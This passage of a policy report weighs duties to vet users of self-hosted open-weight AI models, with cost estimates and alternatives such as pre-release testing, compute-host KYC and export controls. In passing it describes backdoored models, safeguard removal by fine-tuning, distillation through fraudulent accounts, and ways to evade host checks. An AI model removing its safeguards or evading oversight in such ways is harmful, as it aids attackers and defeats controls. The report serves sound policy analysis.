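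A rough calculation, using guessed percentages, shows how much the number of firms covered would depend on the list. The United States has about six million firms with employees. If 1 per cent of them ran an open-weight model on machines they controlled, a duty on every such model would cover 60,000 firms. If 5 per cent of those firms ran a listed model, a duty on listed models alone would cover 3,000.

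### Danger to the buyer and danger from the buyer

The committees were mainly concerned about the safety and independence of companies that adopt Chinese models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. Senator Cotton's office also warns in a letter that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance.

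User checks would not address these dangers, since a bank could pass every check and still be running a model with a backdoor. An American model with no backdoor could also be just as useful to a thief as a Chinese one.

The committees also discussed misuse, noting that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. They described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That case is evidence that open-weight models help attackers, but it doesn't show that an enterprise could have stopped this attacker.

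According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule is based on a model's origin and protects the buyer. Another group of recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", is more relevant to user checks, because a company has to know which models it has before it can control who uses them. The number of American companies using Chinese models for customer service mainly shows how many firms a broad duty would burden, and is little evidence of how many would misuse a model.

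### The July letters

Two groups of companies had already written in defence of open-weight models in July, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions. The larger group signed an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text but lists 273, including DoorDash but not Airbnb or Anysphere. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

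The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against prohibition. They say that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. Many independent teams can also find and fix flaws in an open model. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

The letter does not mention user checks. It warns against "premature restrictions", which could include a heavy vetting duty, but a company could sign it and still support record-keeping. OpenAI signed it while running its own vetting programme, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which are partners in that programme, also signed.

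The other group, the Little Tech Association, sent letters to President Trump, Howard Lutnick and the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, on 22 July. The letters had nearly 200 signatories, according to a Politico figure cited in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They include the start-up investor Y Combinator, which also signed the open letter, and the privacy company Proton.

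The association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. In a passage quoted by IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), it argued that cutting off foreign models would amount to a "tax on intelligence" for American start-ups while competitors abroad kept using the same models. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would collapse immediately under a ban, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. That is an advocate's forecast about losing the models altogether, and a company that could keep its model after filling in a form would be in a very different position.

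### Whether the rules would entrench large labs

Critics also suspect that the large labs want these rules for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others say greater scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture. They argue that rules meant to improve safety would protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

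The motive is plausible, but the effect of a rule matters more than who asked for it, and the other side has a financial interest too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, and several signatories of the open letter make money by hosting open-weight models.

User checks could unintentionally favour closed models. If the law attached duties to every listed model whatever its use, a small company that only sorts customer emails would face paperwork if it ran GLM-5.3 itself but not if it rented a closed model. Closed-model providers would gain an advantage in a market unrelated to hacking. Duties that applied only to security work would treat running an open model and renting a closed one much more evenly.

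In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the open letter that they strengthen competition in at least some uses. But he rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, he said an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to deploy. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

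His example doesn't fully apply to software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. But many organisations install fixes late, and Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed that a model can use a published fix to create an attack before users receive the fix. Tests before release can measure what a model can do, but they are less good at showing whether attackers or defenders will gain, because that also depends on how quickly defenders act. Amodei's objection is therefore a fair reason to doubt the letter's optimism, but it leaves open whether checks on enterprises would shift the balance towards defenders.

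### An estimate of the compliance burden

No regulator has estimated the cost of these duties, so the table below gives estimates for two invented companies. One is a security firm that sells a scanning tool to 200 businesses, which write their own instructions to the model. The other is a consumer platform with an AI assistant. The platform has Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day and DoorDash's 25 model families, all assumed to be listed. If each person has four exchanges a year, the assistant has 7.3 million users.

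An hour of staff time costs $100. The light duty is record-keeping, and the heavy duty adds vetting of every onward user.

| First-year cost | Small security firm | Large consumer platform |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $3 million | $10 billion |
| Setting up logs and procedures | 56 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Reviewing records | 104 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Storage | $500 | $10,000 |
| Light duty, total | $16,500 (0.55% of revenue) | $810,000 (0.008%) |
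| Checking users | $20 and two hours each: $44,000 | $1 each, plus 15 minutes for one in fifty: $10.95 million |
| New sign-up process | 80 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Following up alerts | 260 hours | 7,300 hours |
| Heavy duty, total including records | $94,500 (3.2%) | $12.99 million (0.13%) |

As a share of revenue, the light duty costs the small firm nearly 70 times as much as it costs the large firm, because much of the work is the same however many customers a company has. The heavy duty costs the small firm about 24 times as much by the same measure. A bank that already keeps detailed logs would pay less than either company for the light duty.

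The small firm's cost depends heavily on how long each check takes. At half an hour per customer, the heavy duty would cost about 2.2 per cent of revenue. If each check took ten hours because the firm had to examine contracts and references, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access, the cost would be 8.5 per cent. The table leaves out lost sales, which could be the platform's largest cost if people stopped using the assistant when asked for identification.

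Limiting the heavy duty to users who want advanced security functions would save the platform almost all of the $12 million that vetting adds, because its users want help with bookings. It would save the security firm nothing, because all of its customers want those functions. Exempting small companies instead would be hard to justify, because a small firm that lets strangers direct a hacking model is one of the strongest cases for vetting. The firm could avoid the expense of vetting by having its own staff run the scans and send customers the results, but it would have to pay for more staff.

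## Placing the duty on developers or compute hosts instead

Thousands of companies may run open-weight models, and outsiders can see little of how those models are used. Developers and compute hosts are fewer and easier to find, so many people who accept that there is an accountability gap would place the duty on them instead. Others would punish whoever causes harm rather than restrict access.

### Testing before release

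In its July statement, Anthropic proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic welcomed industry proposals that would apply such tests to models from any country and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

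Testing a model does little unless the result affects how it can be released. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer has to demonstrate safety before making a model more open. Under such a system, a developer might have to offer a strong hacking model only as a hosted service, where user checks are possible, but could publish the weights of a weaker one. Testers of an open-weight model would have to assume that users will remove its refusals, so the developer could pass only by keeping the dangerous ability out of the model, which may not be possible for hacking.

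Moonshot announced on its Kimi website on 16 July that it would release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American institutes tested the model and reported on its hacking abilities and weak safeguards. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway, and neither institute had the power to prevent it.

An American law could give a regulator that power over American developers, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The United States could ban American websites and cloud companies from carrying untested models, as Tech Policy Press suggests, but foreign sites would still carry them.

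Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. It thinks limited cooperation may be possible, at least on biological weapons, because China would benefit too. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. A Chinese testing regime is therefore conceivable, though it would follow Chinese priorities, which may not include the safety of American networks.

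Testing would affect which new models a self-hosting enterprise could get, but not who at the enterprise could use them, what it did to them afterwards, or any model it had already downloaded.

### Customer checks on rented machines

The best-known proposal for compute hosts is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Hosts already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing, and they can convert this into a total number of computing operations. Under the scheme, a host would have to verify the identity of any customer whose total exceeds a threshold, keep records, and report customers who match risk profiles set by the government. The government could also order the host to refuse a customer. Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on controls over chip sales because a host can cut off a customer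 at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be taken back.

The scheme is meant to find companies that train frontier models, and a note excludes running models from its scope. A threshold that suits training would almost never catch someone using a finished model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter used, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An attack that used 100 million tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, an attacker could carry out about five million such attacks before reaching it. A threshold low enough to catch a single attack would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers.

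In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department never made the rule final, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions. The rule would not have required checks on American enterprises.

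A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. This is the closest American law comes to a KYC duty for compute hosts. The bureau is concerned with running models as well as training them.

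According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A bank in New York is outside the rule because of where it is headquartered, and a small Chinese company renting a few servers would be below the threshold.

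### The machines that Kimi K3 needs

Host checks can reach only people who need a host, and whether someone needs one depends on the size of the model. Spheron, which rents out chips, lists Kimi K3's weights at 1,560.94 gigabytes. The weights have to fit in the chips' own fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's GB300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone need at least six chips. They need at least 20 of the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes.

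Six chips would leave little room for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, specifies at least eight GB300s. Together these have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, about 740 more than the weights take up. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a full service, which would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. The headline of 张 (2026), *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum entry cost at 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000.

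Cloud companies own such machines, as do governments, some universities, and large enterprises that want to keep data on their own networks. Small firms mostly rent them. The rental company Vast.ai says in *Kimi K3* that owning an eight-chip server is too expensive for many teams, and it offers the same hardware on demand.

Checks by hosts would therefore cover a small security firm that rents eight chips for its scanning service, and probably an amateur hacker who wanted to run Kimi K3. They would miss a bank with its own data centre, which matters little, and an intelligence service with one, which is more serious. There are also cheaper ways to own enough memory. Sixteen of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, with 128 gigabytes each, could hold the weights, though the model would run much more slowly. Someone could also compress the model to two bits per parameter, which would shrink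 it to about 700 gigabytes and reduce the minimum hardware to three GB300s, but the model would lose some quality.

If a model is small, there may be no host to check its users. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up 15 gigabytes and fit on a good laptop. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models already run on personal devices, and Ansari identifies compression onto consumer hardware as one way capability is moving beyond rules based on large computers. The first models listed as advanced would probably be large, like Kimi K3, but host checks would cover less each year as smaller models caught up.

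### Open models offered as a hosted service

Many companies that want to use Kimi K3 don't need their own copy of the weights or the hardware to run it. 张 reports that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were ready to run it on the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output. 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized company would spend between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month this way, compared with millions for hardware.

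A law could require these hosts to vet customers who want to use a listed model for advanced security work. This would be the most direct way to apply the frontier providers' checks to open-weight models, because the hosts have much the same control over their customers as those providers do. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into a model, but that controls on the platform around it can survive. A host could keep monitoring a customer who had retrained the model to drop its refusals, as long as the customer ran it through the host's service.

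The duty would not reach a company that runs the weights itself. Some arrangements also fall between hosting a model and renting out a machine. Vast.ai offers templates that start Kimi K3 on a rented machine, which the customer then controls. Vast.ai knows which template the customer chose, even if it never looks at a request. A sensible rule could require an identity check before anyone launches a listed model from a template, though a customer could avoid the check by renting a bare machine and copying the weights onto it.

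Strict rules for hosts could also push people towards places with no oversight. Gomes, whose work Ansari cites, concludes that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. The same could happen if a host refuses security work and offers no supervised alternative. A penetration tester turned away by an American host can buy a server, or rent one in a country without the rule. Huawei has announced that its Ascend chips support Kimi K3, so a foreign host may not need American hardware.

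Approving legitimate testers quickly would give them a reason to stay on services where someone can detect misuse. It would do less to keep attackers there, because they have good reason to avoid supervision.

### Export controls on published weights

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals. It generally doesn't cover freely published software, according to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The category excluded open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department never enforced the January 2025 rule, and the November 2026 rule on data centres abolished the category.

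Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain the spread of weights once they are public. In its June directive to Anthropic, the department treated a foreigner's access to a model on Anthropic's servers as a release subject to export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. Oddly, under the new reading, a provider may need a licence to let a foreign customer type a question into a closed model, but generally no licence is needed for a foreign customer to download an entire open-weight model.

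The government could try to restrict the developer instead. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to put companies that copy American models on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Stout points out that a listing would not stop an American from downloading a listed company's model. A ban on the file itself under emergency economic powers would face the exemption for informational materials that courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Restricting weights also raises a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless.

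Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to run KYC checks, destroying the open access that defines such models, and would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is particularly relevant here because a New York bank that downloads a model and uses it in New York isn't exporting anything.

Khawam is more hopeful, and argues that controls can still reduce the risks after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. Given how the law treats published files, the most likely chokepoints are chips, data centres and hosted services, since each involves a continuing supply that somebody can interrupt. The November rule applies such controls to chips and data centres. They would affect a self-hosting enterprise only if it needed to buy or rent hardware that they covered.

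### Punishing misuse

A government could also let anyone use any model and prosecute those who break into systems. This places almost no burden on honest users and treats open and closed models alike. The government also wouldn't have to decide which models are advanced, because the law would punish the attack regardless of the model used.

Punishment is a poor deterrent when attackers expect not to be caught. Suppose a thief stands to gain $50,000 from an attack and has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught. For the attack not to be worth the risk, the penalty would have to be as bad for the thief as losing $5 million. Many attackers also live in countries that won't extradite them. And because punishment comes after the harm, it does little for a hospital that has already had to turn patients away.

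The threat of liability may have more effect on companies that supply access to a model, since they have assets and can be located. That raises the question of which of these companies should be liable.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The standard answer among economists and lawyers is to place the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This differs from the principle that the party in control should bear the duty, because a party may have control but find it very expensive to exercise.

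Stout thinks that firms providing access to models may be the least-cost avoiders because they can see how customers open accounts and pay, whether they hide their location, and what patterns their requests form. His example is three Chinese laboratories that, according to Anthropic, harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which need not look suspicious on its own. Only a company that could compare all the accounts was well placed to find the pattern. The example also shows that the best-placed company can be slow, since 16 million exchanges had already taken place.

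Stout uses the argument to oppose controls on open-weight models, and would have policymakers concentrate on companies that offer access through an API. But those companies include enterprises that sell access to a downloaded model. The small security firm from the earlier cost estimate would spend $94,500 in its first year on vetting customers and keeping records. The checks would be well worth the money if they stopped one customer a year from using the firm's tool for an attack that costs the victims $500,000. The model's original developer could not have stopped the attack, because it never sees the firm's customers.

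The answer depends on both numbers. If such an attack happened only once in ten years, the checks would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year, which is less than they cost. If 60 per cent of the customers turned away would carry out the same attack with their own copy, checks that stopped one a year would prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year. Vetting customers would prevent nothing at a bank with no outside users, and the same reasoning would favour controls on the bank's software agents.

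When an attacker runs a private copy, no supplier can intervene, and the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost is often the potential victim, who can install security updates and watch for intruders. Stout argues that open-weight models can make this affordable by doing jobs such as spotting phishing emails and reviewing logs on a very large scale. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the security systems built for its AI Cyber Challenge as open source, a decision he attributes partly to the need for affordable defense.

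The options compare as follows, with vetting by the enterprise included for reference.

| Option | Coverage | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | New models from developers the law can reach; no users, modified copies or earlier releases | Testing and delay for a few developers; enterprises lose models that fail | Good for domestic developers, poor for foreign ones |
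| Identity checks on rented machines | Enterprises that rent; not those that own machines or run small models | Low, since hosts already bill these customers | Good at hosts in participating countries, but hosts seldom know which model is running |
| Vetting by hosts of listed open models | Users of the hosted service; no self-hosting | Similar to vetting at frontier providers | Good, because the host can refuse, watch and cut off users |
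| Export controls | Chips, overseas data centres and possibly hosted access; generally not published weights | Licences and customer checks for chip and data-centre companies | Moderate for hardware, very poor for files |
| Punishing misuse | Attackers using any model, if the police can identify and reach them | Almost none for honest users, but victims suffer the harm first | Poor against anonymous or foreign attackers |
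| Vetting by the enterprise | Customers and staff who direct its copy; not attackers with their own | About 3 per cent of revenue for the small security firm, far less for a large platform | Moderate for products on sale, weak for internal use without audits |
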